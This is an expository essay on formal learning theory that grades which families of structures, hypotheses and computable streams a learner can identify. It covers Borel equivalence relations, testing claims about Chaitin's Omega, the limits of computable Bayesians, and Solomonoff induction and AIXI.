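- There are learnable families of linear orderings of every finite size. For a family of three, put a copy of the rational numbers in the middle of each ordering and add three elements before it and one after it, two before and two after, or one before and three after. "At least three consecutive elements at the start" picks out one ordering, "at least two at each end" another, and "at least three at the finish" the last.
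- No infinite family of infinite linear orderings is learnable. A Σ2 sentence can report only finitely much about the two ends and about runs of consecutive elements in between. In an infinite family, some ordering's report always holds of another ordering too.
- Some infinite families of graphs are learnable without any change of mind. If the nth graph consists of infinitely many cycles of length n, the first cycle to appear gives the answer.

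These results concern learners with unlimited computing power. Nikolay Bazhenov and Luca San Mauro also constructed a pair of structures that is learnable, but not by any program.

So far the learner has had the equivalent of Gold's informant. *Learning Families of Algebraic Structures from Text* (2024) proves the corresponding criterion for text, using a restricted, "positive" kind of infinitary Σ2 sentence. The restriction matters even for pairs of structures. Suppose an infinite graph has either all possible edges or all but one. A learner who sees which edges are missing needs at most one change of mind, but a learner who sees only the edges present fails, as Gold's linguist does on the languages that lack at most one string.

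### Grading the families that nobody can learn

The Σ2 criterion separates learnable families from unlearnable ones but does not compare the unlearnable ones. Bazhenov, Cipriani and San Mauro (2021), in *Learning algebraic structures with the help of Borel equivalence relations*, therefore turned to the relation E0, which holds between two infinite sequences if they agree from some position on. They proved that a family is learnable if and only if its learning problem reduces continuously to E0. Such a reduction translates data streams into sequences so that two streams describe isomorphic structures exactly if E0 holds between their translations.

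A successful learner can produce a translation by writing down the number of each conjecture she makes. Any two copies of the fifth structure then produce sequences that end in 5, 5, 5, …, and copies of different structures produce sequences that never agree permanently. Conversely, given a translation, let βi be its output on one copy of the ith structure. The claim "the output agrees with βi from place m on" is refutable, so the learner can work through these claims, for all i and m, in the same way as before.

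Replacing E0 with a stronger relation gives a weaker notion of learning, and the relation a family needs measures how far the family is from learnable. The 2021 paper examines five standard relations from descriptive set theory, the branch of logic that studies Borel sets. Some compare infinite tables whose rows are infinite sequences.

| Relation | Two sequences or tables match if | What it adds to E0 |
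|---|---|---|
| E1 | all but finitely many rows are identical | nothing |
| E2 | the sum of 1/(k+1) over all places k where they differ is finite | nothing |
| E3 | each row agrees with its counterpart from some place on | some infinite families, but no finite ones |
| Z0 | the share of places where they differ tends to zero | no finite families, and at least the infinite ones that E3 adds |
| Eset | they have the same rows, in any order and with any repetitions | some finite families too |

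E1 and E2 are strictly stronger than E0 as relations, but they don't make any more countable families learnable. For E1, let βi now be the table for the ith structure. There is an infinite list of places, at most one in each row, where any two of these tables differ infinitely often. An output that matches its table in all but finitely many rows also matches it at all but finitely many of these places, so the two eventually agree there.

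The example for E3 uses structures made of infinitely many numbered boxes, each holding a copy of the natural numbers or of the negative integers. The family contains every such structure in which at least one box, but only finitely many, holds the negative integers. The logician can translate the family into E3 by running the rule for the two ends separately in each box and writing its verdicts in the corresponding row. She cannot learn the family in the ordinary sense, because a Σ2 sentence about one of these structures names elements from only finitely many boxes. The sentence stays true if a later box changes from one ordering to the other, since both orderings contain the same finite patterns. Each hypothesis in this family is Π2, because it is an infinite conjunction of Δ2 claims about single boxes. With finitely many structures, E3 gives no advantage over ordinary learning, because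 finitely many rows are enough to distinguish them.

Z0 uses the same kind of condition as the claim about a coin's limiting frequency. As of 2024, it was not known whether Z0 adds any family that E3 does not.

Eset is enough to tell the natural numbers from the integers. For every i, the translation always includes a row of i zeros followed by ones. Each card also gets its own row, which has zeros until a card appears to its left and ones from then on. In a copy of the natural numbers, the leftmost card's row is all zeros. In a copy of the integers, every card's row eventually turns to ones, so it repeats a row already in the table.

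The 2021 definition required a translation to work on every data stream, including those that the family excludes. In 2024, Bazhenov and colleagues dropped this requirement. Their example is a graph that has infinitely many isolated points and either one triangle or one square. A learner can decide between the two with certainty by waiting for one of the figures to appear. But if a translation must also work on a graph with neither figure, it cannot assign one exact sequence to all triangle graphs and a different one to all square graphs. Given only isolated points, its output must eventually differ from one of the two sequences, and one could then add the corresponding figure, which makes the output wrong. Under the new definition, the grade depends only on the streams that the learner considers possible, like every other grade so far.

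### Comparing structures two at a time

The 2024 paper also finds criteria for other standards of success, using Σ1 as well as Σ2 sentences.

| What the learner must do | Condition on the family |
|---|---|
| Make a single conjecture and be right | Each structure satisfies a Σ1 sentence that no other satisfies |
| Eventually name every wrong structure and never the right one | Of any two structures, each satisfies a Σ1 sentence that the other does not |
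| Settle on the right structure and never abandon it once she has named it | No two structures satisfy the same Σ1 sentences, and each satisfies one that fails in every structure whose true Σ1 sentences are only some of its own |
| Settle on the right structure | Each structure satisfies a Σ2 sentence that no other satisfies |
| Name the right structure infinitely often and every other only finitely often | Of any two structures, each satisfies a Σ2 sentence that the other does not |

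The third row describes a learner who avoids the regressive changes of mind that Genin and Kelly count. The natural numbers and the negative integers fail this condition because they contain the same finite orderings and so satisfy the same Σ1 sentences. Any reliable learner of this pair can therefore switch from the right answer to the wrong one and then have to switch back. The family of boxes meets the condition in the last row, though no one can learn it in the limit.

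Two structures may also differ in only one direction, so that only one satisfies a sentence that the other does not. Suppose the nth graph has one cycle of each length from 3 to n, another graph has one cycle of every length from 3 up, and all of them have infinitely many isolated points. This is Gold's unlearnable family in another form, and his demon defeats every learner here too. But any two of the graphs satisfy different Σ1 sentences. A translation can list the lengths of the cycles as they appear, and two graphs are isomorphic exactly if their lists contain the same numbers. Bazhenov and colleagues call this relation between sequences Erange. As a standard for learning, it is neither stronger nor weaker than E0, since it handles this family but cannot handle the natural numbers and the negative integers, which E0 can.

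*On the learning power of Friedman-Stanley jumps* (Cipriani, Marcone and San Mauro, 2025) extended this to all finite levels. The Friedman–Stanley jump of a relation E relates two lists if every entry of each is E-related to some entry of the other. The jump of equality between numbers is Erange, and the jump of equality between sequences is Eset. Applying the jump n times to equality between numbers gives a relation that handles exactly the families in which any two structures differ on some infinitary sentence of level Σ2n−1. Applying it n times to equality between sequences gives level Σ2n.

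The ordering of the natural numbers satisfies the same Σ2 sentences as infinitely many copies of it laid end to end, so even Eset cannot separate the two. Only the second satisfies the Σ3 sentence "some element other than the least has no immediate predecessor", so applying the jump twice to equality between numbers is enough to separate them.

Cipriani and colleagues also prove that each of these repeated jumps handles a family if it handles every pair in the family. E0 does not have this property, since the logician can learn any two members of the family of boxes by watching one box where they differ, but she cannot learn the whole family. Although E0 is stronger than equality between sequences, the jumps of the two handle the same families.

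### One learner for every list

All these results concern countable families that the learner knows in advance. In *Learning equivalence relations on Polish spaces*, Rossegger, Slaman and Steifer (2024) ask instead when a whole equivalence relation is learnable. Polish spaces are a large class of spaces that includes the infinite binary sequences and the real line. The learner receives, bit by bit, a sequence x and an infinite list of sequences x0, x1, x2, …, at least one of which is equivalent to x. She must settle on the index of such a sequence, using one method that works for every list.

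They prove that this is possible if and only if the relation, as a set of pairs, is Σ2 in the Borel hierarchy. If it is Σ2, so is each claim "x is equivalent to xi", and the method of listing refutable claims works again. The proof of the converse is harder and uses forcing, a technique from set theory, to show that finite parts of a sufficiently typical list already determine what the learner will settle on.

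E0 is therefore learnable in this sense, but Z0 is not. If Z0 were learnable, the set of sequences in which the share of ones tends to zero would be Σ2, whereas it is Π3-complete.

However, a learnable relation need not reduce to E0. One example concerns the black-and-white colourings of an infinite network of points. From every point one can step north, south, east or west, and no route returns to its start without retracing steps. Two colourings are equivalent if one of them, seen from some point, looks exactly like the other seen from its starting point. This relation is Σ2, because there must be a single point from which the view matches everywhere. But it does not reduce to E0, even by a Borel translation, a much weaker requirement than a continuous one. The 2021 criterion is consistent with this because it covers only countably many equivalence classes at a time.

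If the method may depend on the list, many more relations are learnable, including every relation whose equivalence classes are all countable. The learner can have a complete catalogue of the class of each xi and conjecture the first catalogued sequence that fits the data on x.

Letting the learner alternate forever between equivalent correct answers does not change which relations are learnable, whether or not one method must serve all lists. It did make a difference for the language learners that Beros studied, because they had to be programs. Rossegger and colleagues prove that the set of learnable equivalence relations is complete for the class Π¹₁, whose definitions quantify over all infinite sequences as well as over numbers. This class lies above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, and so far above Beros's Σ4-complete question about families of languages.

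## A testable theory whose predictions cannot be computed

Most of the results about infinite orderings put no limit on the learner's computing power. If the learner has to be a program, the same hypothesis can get a higher grade, because the program may be unable to compute the hypothesis's next prediction. Suppose a physicist receives a sealed box that prints one binary digit after another. Its maker claims these are the digits of Ω, a number no program can compute.

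The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined Ω as the probability that a program eventually halts when each of its bits is chosen by a fair coin toss. The program is written in a language where every program marks its own end. A given program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so Ω is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that halt. Its value depends on the programming language.

According to *The Halting Probability Omega*, the first N digits of Ω would solve the halting problem for all programs of up to N bits. If all programs run in parallel, the total probability of those that have halted rises towards Ω. Once this total reaches the number formed by the first N digits, no other program of up to N bits can halt, because it would add at least 2⁻ᴺ and push the total past Ω.

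### One hypothesis, two grades

"The box prints Ω" is true on only one stream. A single stream is a closed set, so the hypothesis is Π1 in the Borel hierarchy. This means that if it is false, an ideal learner with unlimited computing power can refute it with certainty, by comparing each digit with the corresponding digit of Ω and rejecting it at the first difference.

The physicist has only a computer, so the arithmetical hierarchy gives the relevant grade. The hypothesis about the box is Π2 in that hierarchy and combines two claims about the printed number x.

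- x is not smaller than Ω. If it is smaller, the running total eventually exceeds it, and the computer can reject the hypothesis for good. This claim is Π1.
- x is not larger than Ω. That is, for every k there is a stage at which the running total has reached the number formed by the first k printed digits. This claim is Π2.

The computer can therefore refute the hypothesis in the limit. It returns 1 whenever the total catches up with one more printed digit, and 0 otherwise. If the box prints Ω, this happens infinitely often, so the verdicts never settle on 0. If x is larger than Ω, the total never reaches some initial part of x, and the computer returns 0 from then on. At any moment, though, the physicist cannot tell whether x is too large or the total is just rising slowly.

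### Why no program settles on "true"

The hypothesis that the box prints Ω is not Σ2, so no program can give verdicts that settle on 1 if and only if the hypothesis is true. This follows because Ω is uncomputable and, by a lemma of Kelly and Schulte, a program can verify in the limit that a binary stream is s only if some program can compute s.

Suppose first that a program can refute "the stream is s" with certainty. A second program can then compute the nth digit of s. It lists all binary sequences of length n, then of length n + 1, and so on, and discards those that the first program has refuted. The initial parts of s always survive. If at every length some sequence with the wrong nth digit also survived, these sequences would form an infinite tree with at most two branches at each point. By König's lemma the tree would contain an infinite path, which would be a stream other than s that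 the first program never refutes, contrary to our assumption. So at some length all the survivors have the same nth digit, which is the nth digit of s.

Now suppose a program only verifies "the stream is s" in the limit. On s it returns 1 at every stage after some stage m. Another program can then refute the hypothesis with certainty by rejecting any stream on which the first program returns something other than 1 after stage m. A program with the right m built in exists even if nobody knows m, so s is computable. Since Ω is not computable, no program can verify "the stream is Ω" in the limit.

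Leshem (2018) used a similar tree argument in *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis* to prove the weaker result that no program can decide in the limit whether a box prints a given non-computable sequence. The physicist David Deutsch had argued that experiments cannot support the claim that a box prints such a sequence, since any finite experiment has a finite output, which a program could also produce. The same argument would also rule out experimental support for "all ravens are black". Leshem avoids it by requiring only that the verdicts eventually settle on the right answer.

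Leshem infers that if a Turing machine can simulate every physical process (the physical Church–Turing thesis), no experiment can refute the claim that a process yields a non-computable number. This goes too far for Ω. Leshem calls a theory falsifiable only if the verdicts settle whether it is true or false, which is decidability in the limit. The physicist's computer can still refute the claim in the limit, because its verdicts settle on "false" if the box does not print Ω, though they do not settle on "true" if it does. Leshem's conclusion is right for most non-computable sequences, because each program can refute at most one single-stream hypothesis in the limit, and there are only countably many programs.

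Some questions about non-computable sets are easier. Let A be a Δ2 set of whole numbers, such as the code numbers of programs that halt. Leshem shows that, given independent observations of a random quantity with finite variance, a program can decide in the limit, with probability one, whether the quantity's mean belongs to A. The program estimates the mean, checks whether it is a whole number, and then investigates whether that one number is in A. The box's output, by contrast, contains the answers to infinitely many halting questions.

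### A box that shows its working

Suppose the theory is now that the box prints a pair at each step n: the nth digit of Ω and the first stage from which the running total keeps its first n digits unchanged. If this theory is false, a program can refute it with certainty. Given the nth pair (d, m), the program checks that the total at stage m has nth digit d and that the first n digits were different at stage m − 1. It rejects the theory if either check fails, or if the first n digits ever change after stage m as it keeps running programs. A correct pair passes all these tests, and a wrong pair eventually fails one. But no program can compute the theory's predictions, because they include the digits of Ω.

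The tree argument fails here because a stage can be any whole number, so the tree has infinitely many branches at each point and need not contain an infinite path. If the box had to write each stage in binary, the theory would be Π2 again, because the box might write a single endless number without any finite part of the output contradicting the theory.

### Testing compared with predicting

Kelly and Schulte asked how hard it can be, in general, to derive a theory's predictions if a program can test the theory. They formalize prediction as the question of whether the theory and the data so far together entail that observation o will occur at stage n. The link that Gold and Putnam found between standards of success and arithmetical levels also holds for questions about numbers, so the same scale applies to both testing and prediction. The table shows the maximum difficulty of the prediction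 question.

| What a program can do with the theory | Theory true on one stream, finitely many possible observations | Theory true on one stream, infinitely many | Any theory, finitely many | Any theory, infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide it with certainty | cannot occur | cannot occur | Δ1 | Π1 |
| Verify it with certainty | cannot occur | cannot occur | Π1 | Π1 |
| Refute it with certainty | Δ1 | no bound | Σ1 | no bound |
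| Decide it in the limit | Δ1 | no bound | Π2 | no bound |
| Verify it in the limit | Δ1 | no bound | Π2 | no bound |
| Refute it in the limit | no bound | no bound | no bound | no bound |

"No bound" means that the predictions can lie above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. The cases marked "cannot occur" assume that at least two observations are possible at each stage, so no finite amount of data can single out one stream. Kelly and Schulte prove that none of the bounds can be lowered.

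Even a theory that a program can decide with certainty may make predictions that no program can confirm. In Kelly and Schulte's example, the first observation is a number x. Under the theory, the observation at position x is either 0 or a number of steps within which program x halts when given its own number as input. A program can test this by waiting for that observation and, if it is not 0, running program x for that many steps. But after the first observation, the theory entails a 0 at position x exactly if program x never halts on that input, which no program can confirm in general.

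A theory can also be hard to test even though its predictions are easy to compute. The hypothesis "only finitely many swans are black" entails nothing about any unexamined swan, so a trivial program can answer every question about what the hypothesis predicts. But no learner can refute it, even in the limit.

### A theory above every level

The entry is "no bound" even for a theory that a program can refute with certainty and that is true on only one stream. Kelly and Schulte construct such a theory by adapting a result of David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. They arrange statements about whole numbers in levels. A level-1 statement says that a certain program halts on a certain input. A level-2 statement says that at least one of an infinite list of level-1 statements is false, and each higher level makes the same kind of claim about the level below it. Together, these statements cover every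 question that the arithmetical hierarchy can grade.

Suppose a box prints 1 for each true statement and 0 for each false one. Two rules determine all its output. A level-1 statement gets 1 exactly if its program halts, and a higher statement gets 1 exactly if at least one statement on its list gets 0. The theory that the box follows these rules is Π2, because it requires every 1 to have a witness, either a halting time or a listed statement that gets 0. No formula of arithmetic defines the box's output. If a formula with n quantifiers did, every statement at every level would reduce to a question of level n, and the arithmetical hierarchy would stop at level n, which it does not.

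Now suppose the box also prints the smallest witness with each 1. Kelly and Schulte call the resulting stream δ, and a program can refute "the box prints δ" with certainty if it is false. The program checks each witness against the other printed answers and, for each printed 0, keeps searching for a witness that would show the 0 is wrong.

To see why every false stream fails, suppose the box wrongly prints 0 for a true level-5 statement. Some level-4 statement on its list is false. If the box prints 0 for that one, the two answers conflict. If it prints 1, it is wrong again, one level down. The same reasoning applies at each level until either two printed answers conflict or the box is wrong about a level-1 statement. The program detects a level-1 error by running the program that the statement is about.

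The program needs later observations to refute the theory. After a single wrong answer about a level-5 statement, the data already contradict the theory, but no computation on those data alone is sure to reveal the contradiction. Kelly and Schulte think this blurs the line between formal and empirical inquiry, because the program uses the box's future output to determine whether the box's past output was logically compatible with the theory. They leave open whether any theory of scientific interest behaves like this, and note that work on non-computable physics has not reached such high levels.

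### Rejecting a theory at once

Bayesian agents cannot wait in this way. An agent who conditions on her data must give a theory probability 0 as soon as the data contradict it. The belief-revision theory of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson also requires agents to reject a theory as soon as the data contradict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this requirement the norm of consistency. It does not prevent an ideal agent from finding the truth here, but it can prevent a computationally limited one from doing so.

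The effect occurs even with binary data. Suppose a box prints 1 or 0 for each program in turn, and the theory is that it never prints 1 for a program that halts. If the theory is false, a computer with unlimited time can refute it with certainty by running every program that gets a 1 until one halts.

Suppose a program obeyed the norm and never settled on "false" when the theory is true. We could then use it to decide whether any program n halts. We give it a stream with a 1 at position n and 0s everywhere else. If program n halts, the norm requires the verdict "false" from position n onwards. If program n never halts, the theory is true on this stream, so some other verdict must appear at position n or later. Running program n while waiting for such a verdict would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So, unlike the patient computer, every program that obeys the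 norm settles on "false" on some stream where the theory is true.

An agent who could solve the halting problem would not fail on this example, but Kelly and Schulte use δ to show that much stronger agents also fail. Suppose a method returns 0 on all data that contradict "the box prints δ", and does not settle on 0 if the box does print δ. Then every finite sequence on which it returns a nonzero value is an initial part of δ, and there are arbitrarily long sequences of this kind. We can find the nth entry of δ by searching for such a sequence longer than n and reading off its nth entry. If a formula of arithmetic defined the method, another would therefore define δ, but no formula of arithmetic does. So no Bayesian whose degrees of belief are arithmetically definable can gradually decide this theory, even though an ordinary program can refute it with certainty.

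Another of their theories is too hard even for some agents that no formula of arithmetic can describe. The first observation is the number of a maze whose junctions may have infinitely many exits, and the theory predicts that the later observations trace an endless route through it. To test the theory, a program only has to check that each step is allowed. But an agent who obeys the norm must know from the maze's number alone whether an endless route exists, a question that quantifies over infinite sequences.

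### What a Bayesian can reply

She can say that she succeeds with probability one, by the Bayesian convergence theorem. Kelly and Schulte leave the reader to decide whether this means their standard is too strict or hers is too lax.

For δ, her standard is too lax. If an agent gives δ a positive prior probability, her confidence in it tends to 1 as long as the data agree with it and drops to 0 once they disagree, so she succeeds on every stream. By the argument above, such an agent's beliefs cannot be arithmetically definable. So any agent with arithmetically definable beliefs gives δ probability zero, and no amount of agreeing data raises it. She is wrong only on the one stream on which the theory is true, and so does no better than a method that ignores the data and always returns 0.

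She can also reply that her norms describe an ideal reasoner, and results about reasoners without computational limits support this. According to the Stanford entry, the philosopher John Earman conjectured that any problem with a reliable method has a reliable Bayesian one. Cory Juhl proved this for problems with two possible observations, and the general case is open. For prediction, *Things Bayes can't do* (2016) reports that if some predictor's error vanishes on every source in a class, some Bayesian predictor's error does too, but that Bayesian methods can fall short if the true source may lie outside the class. These results don't conflict with Kelly and Schulte's argument, which concerns reasoners with computational limits.

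But then the norm gives no reason to criticise a limited reasoner who waits. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* describes a dispute over such norms. The philosopher Jennifer Carr defends ideal norms because theories of limited rationality have no principled way to decide which human limitations excuse an agent. David Thorstad replies that an agent's fixed cognitive architecture provides one. Lopez-Wild proposes a middle way that ignores limits of time and memory but requires the agent's beliefs to be computable, arguing that nobody is obliged to do what no computable agent can do. This makes the Bayesian norms more realistic but does not answer the objection, because a computable Bayesian still gives δ probability zero, even though a computable non-Bayesian can test it reliably.

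The most promising reply is that a limited agent should be uncertain about logic as well as about the world. If she does not know that the data contradict a theory, she may keep some confidence in it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) develops this idea with a "logical inductor", which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, though the paper acknowledges that the way it updates its beliefs is not very transparent. This reply gives up the norm of consistency, as Kelly and Schulte recommend. For δ, the agent must also treat later observations as evidence about arithmetic, since thinking longer about the earlier ones is not enough.

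The reply also requires giving up other parts of the Bayesian ideal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that no computable probability distribution is consistent with all consequences of sound theories. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no arithmetically definable probability function fits a framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. Such a function would give probability 1 to exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, so arithmetical truth would be definable in arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible.

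Gaifman and Snir had proposed requiring definability only for the probabilities of simple empirical sentences, arguing that these determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that there would then be no reason to include arithmetic in the language. If an assignment of probabilities has to respect only what is provable, it can be arithmetically definable but not computable.

A Bayesian can rightly call δ contrived, but the box that marks programs is not, and it is enough to defeat every computable agent who obeys the norm. Limits on computing power also hurt Bayesians in the kind of learning that Gold studied. As *On the computability of conditional probability* (2010) reports, Daniel Osherson, Michael Stob and Scott Weinstein showed in 1988 that a learner who always names the most probable set given the data can fail to identify a set that another computable learner identifies.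 For predicting binary streams, *Mechanical Turkeys* (Belot 2024) finds that computable Bayesians can imitate more powerful learners, but in general cannot then become highly confident of their predictions, however much data they see.

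## Predicting any computable sequence: universal Bayesian prediction and reliable learning

The box that prints Ω is hard to test because no program can compute its output. Suppose instead that the data is a computable stream of 0s and 1s. A forecaster knows that some program prints the stream, but not which one. She watches the stream and, before each digit appears, states the probability that it will be a 1.

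There are only countably many programs, so only countably many streams are computable. If the stream is computable, a learner with unlimited computing power can list the computable streams and conjecture the first one that agrees with the data. After finitely many refutations she settles on the right one, and from then on she predicts every digit correctly and can answer any question about the stream, even whether it has only finitely many 1s. But if all streams are possible, no learner can decide in the limit whether the stream is computable. Every finite sequence begins some computable stream, so by the Baire argument used for rational biases, "the stream is computable" is Σ2 but not Π2 in the Borel hierarchy.

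### Putnam's diagonal argument

A computable predictor does much worse. In his 1963 critique of Carnap, Putnam showed that for every computable predictor there is a computable stream that it never learns to predict.

We build the stream digit by digit. At each step, we compute the predictor's probability that the next digit is 1, to within 0.1. If this estimate is at least one half, we make the digit a 0, and otherwise a 1. The predictor therefore never gives the digit that appears a probability above 0.6. A program can follow this procedure, so the stream is computable.

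Laplace's rule, one of Carnap's inductive methods, shows how simple the stream can be. After k ones among n digits, the rule gives the next digit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being a 1. These probabilities are fractions, so we need no approximation. The first probability is 1/2, so we write 0. The next is 1/3, so we write 1. The third is 1/2 again, so we write 0. Continuing this way produces 010101…, and Laplace's rule never gives the digit that comes next more than an even chance.

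Adding a test for alternating digits repairs the rule, but the repaired rule is still a program, so some other stream defeats it. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) presents this as a conflict between two conditions on a universal predictor. It should be computable, and it should converge to the right predictions on every computable stream, but no predictor meets both conditions.

### Naming the program

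A learner identifies a stream if its conjectures settle on one program that prints exactly that stream. Gold proved that no computable learner identifies every computable stream.

Suppose a learner could settle on a correct program for every computable stream. For any finite sequence σ, the streams σ000… and σ111… are computable and different, so the learner must settle on different programs for them. On at least one of them, it must therefore abandon the conjecture it makes after σ. We extend σ with 0s and with 1s in parallel until we find an extension that makes the learner change its conjecture. Repeating this from each new extension produces a computable stream on which the learner never settles.

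A learner can succeed on smaller families. *Algorithmic Scientific Inference Within Our Computable Expected Reality* (Case 2011) reports that Gold and the Blums showed how to identify all functions computable in polynomial time. A program can list these functions by attaching a time limit to each candidate, and the learner conjectures the first candidate that agrees with the data. A forecaster can also use this list to predict, and Putnam's argument then gives a stream that it fails to predict, which is computable but not in polynomial time.

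Relaxing the standard of success also makes more families identifiable. Case and Carl Smith allowed the final program to be wrong about at most one data point, then two, and so on, and proved that each extra error enlarges the range of identifiable families. Allowing any finite number of errors enlarges it further, and letting the learner switch forever between different correct programs enlarges it again. One computable learner succeeds on every computable function only at the loosest standard, which allows both endless switching and finitely many errors in each program. Case and Smith credited this result to Leo Harrington.

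Leonard Adleman and Manuel Blum asked instead how much outside help a learner would need to identify every computable function in Gold's strict sense. The help comes from an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers questions that any program may be unable to answer. They showed that an oracle is enough if and only if it is "high", meaning that a program that consults it can compute a function that eventually exceeds every computable function.

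Such a g is enough. The learner goes through all pairs of a program e and a number c, and conjectures the first pair for which program e has printed every digit observed so far correctly, taking at most g(n) + c steps for digit n. If program e prints the stream, its running time is a computable function, so g exceeds it at all but finitely many digits, and a large enough c covers the exceptions. A wrong pair eventually fails the test, so a program that has g can refute it, and the method for swans with finitely many exceptions works again.

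An oracle for the halting problem is high, but so are some weaker oracles. Some oracles weaker than the halting problem are therefore enough to identify every computable stream, which no program can do without an oracle.

### Solomonoff's universal predictor

Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal predictor in 1964, and Leonid Levin later made the definition rigorous. Suppose a universal computer runs a program whose bits come from fair coin tosses. M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the sequence x. After seeing x, the predictor assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1. Short programs are more likely to come up than long ones, so M gives higher probability to sequences that have a short program.

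M is also a Bayesian mixture over all data sources whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. For some of these sources the probabilities add up to less than one, because a program may stop printing after finitely many digits. Mathematicians call such an assignment of probabilities a semimeasure.

Suppose that a 100-bit program prints the stream. The coin tosses produce this program with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so M(x) is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for every initial part x of the stream. But M(x) is at most the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to the successive digits of x. If the predictor's loss on each digit is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to that digit, its total loss over the infinite stream is at most 100 bits.

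| Probability given to the digit that appears | Cost each time | How often this can happen |
|---|---|---|
| one half or less | at least 1 bit | at most 100 times |
| 90% or less | at least 0.152 bits | at most 657 times |
| 99% or less | at least 0.0145 bits | at most 6,896 times |

A forecaster who always says one half pays a million bits over the first million digits.

The bound limits the total loss but not how late a loss may occur. A short program can print 0s for a trillion digits and then switch to 1s, and the predictor will fail to predict the switch. The figure of 100 bits also depends on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another.

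If a random source produces the stream, a similar bound holds for the difference between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones. For a source with a 100-bit program, the expected sum of the squared differences is less than 35, so by Markov's inequality the expected number of predictions off by more than 0.1 is below 3,500. Hutter also compared the predictor's wrong guesses with those of someone who knows the source. If that person makes E wrong guesses, the predictor's excess over E grows no faster than the square root of E.

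These bounds are consistent with Putnam's theorem because the universal predictor is not computable. If it were, Putnam's construction would produce a computable stream on which its loss was at least 0.7 bits on every digit. That would contradict the bound, which limits its total loss on that stream to a fixed number.

### How far from computable

A program can approximate M(x) from below in the same way as Ω, by adding 2⁻ⁿ whenever a program of n bits has printed x. But a prediction is a ratio of two such values, so its approximation may rise and fall before it settles, and we never know how close it is to the true value.

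In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that M is Σ1 in the arithmetical hierarchy and its predictions are Δ2, or "limit computable". Without the contribution of programs that print only finitely many digits, the predictions are still Δ3, but for some universal machines they are no longer limit computable.

AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Hutter, uses such a mixture to predict the results of its actions and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that AIXI is not limit computable under Hutter's original definition of reward over an infinite future. One obstacle is that successive approximation cannot reliably detect an exact tie between two actions. The other is that the definition considers only futures in which the environment never stops responding. The agent becomes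 limit computable if it may choose any action within ε of the best and a recursive definition replaces the original one.

Leike and Hutter grade the agent, while Kelly grades the question. A low grade for an agent means that a computer can approximate it, but does not make any question easier. "All digits are 0" is Π1 whichever agent investigates it, and the universal predictor is Δ2. "Only finitely many digits are 1" is Σ2-complete if all streams are possible, so no agent can decide it in the limit, however high the agent's grade.

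Universal agents face a further difficulty when they interact. Each agent's environment then contains the other agent, and no such environment is in its mixture, so each assigns the true environment probability zero. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, solve it with a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether it will print 1 with probability above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability. The program then prints 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the rules allow either answer. Putnam's construction fails against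 such an oracle because a program designed to contradict the oracle's answer prints 0 or 1 at random.

Some reflective oracles are limit computable. Wyeth and colleagues use one to construct a class of limit-computable strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the class. Players use Thompson sampling, which means they draw one possible environment at random from their current beliefs and act as if it were the true one. They converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even if they do not know the game. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain much by changing only their own strategy.

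*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies reflective oracles, and a variant called reflective universal inductors, to the same problem. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the probability that semimeasures leave unassigned as ignorance about what happens next, and finds conditions under which a program can approximate the value of a strategy from below. This property is stronger than limit computability, but the result does not directly improve the known approximations to AIXI.

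### Is the universal predictor universal?

Sterkenburg distinguishes two reasons for calling Solomonoff's predictor universal. The first is that it converges on all computable sources, which assumes that nature is computable, a claim that is hard to evaluate. The second requires no such assumption. On every sequence, even an uncomputable one, the predictor's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, which depends on the weight the mixture gives that predictor. This resembles Reichenbach's defence of induction, which holds that induction does well whenever any method does.

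But a comparison of possible methods should include only methods that someone could use, and the universal predictor is not one of them. Enlarging the class of methods does not help. A program can approximate the semimeasure M from below, but Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate M's predictions this way. If one could, we could write 1s until the approximation showed a probability above one half for another 1, then write a 0, and repeat this forever. The resulting computable stream would surprise the predictor infinitely often. With stronger oracles, the same arguments rule out a universal predictor at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

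Limit computability does not make the method usable in practice either. A forecaster has to announce a number before the next digit arrives, so she has to stop approximating. If a program decides when to stop, the procedure is computable and fails on some computable stream. If no program does, the procedure is no more usable than the original method.

Advocates also claim that the predictor justifies Ockham's razor, because it favours streams with short programs. Sterkenburg replies that its reliability comes from giving every source in the class some positive weight. The same predictors can also be represented in ways that give short programs no special role. He is also sceptical about using the predictor as a gold standard for machine learning, because any computable method counts as an approximation to it for a suitably chosen universal machine. The philosopher Sven Neth argues that those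 who recommend approximations cannot answer the worry about the choice of machine by saying that all choices agree in the limit, because two computable approximations need not.

These objections seem right about what the theory can recommend. The bound is still a theorem, and it is informative about any computable mixture. If a forecaster lists 1,000 predictors and weights them equally, the mixture's total log loss will never exceed that of the best predictor by more than ten bits.

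### Certain to converge

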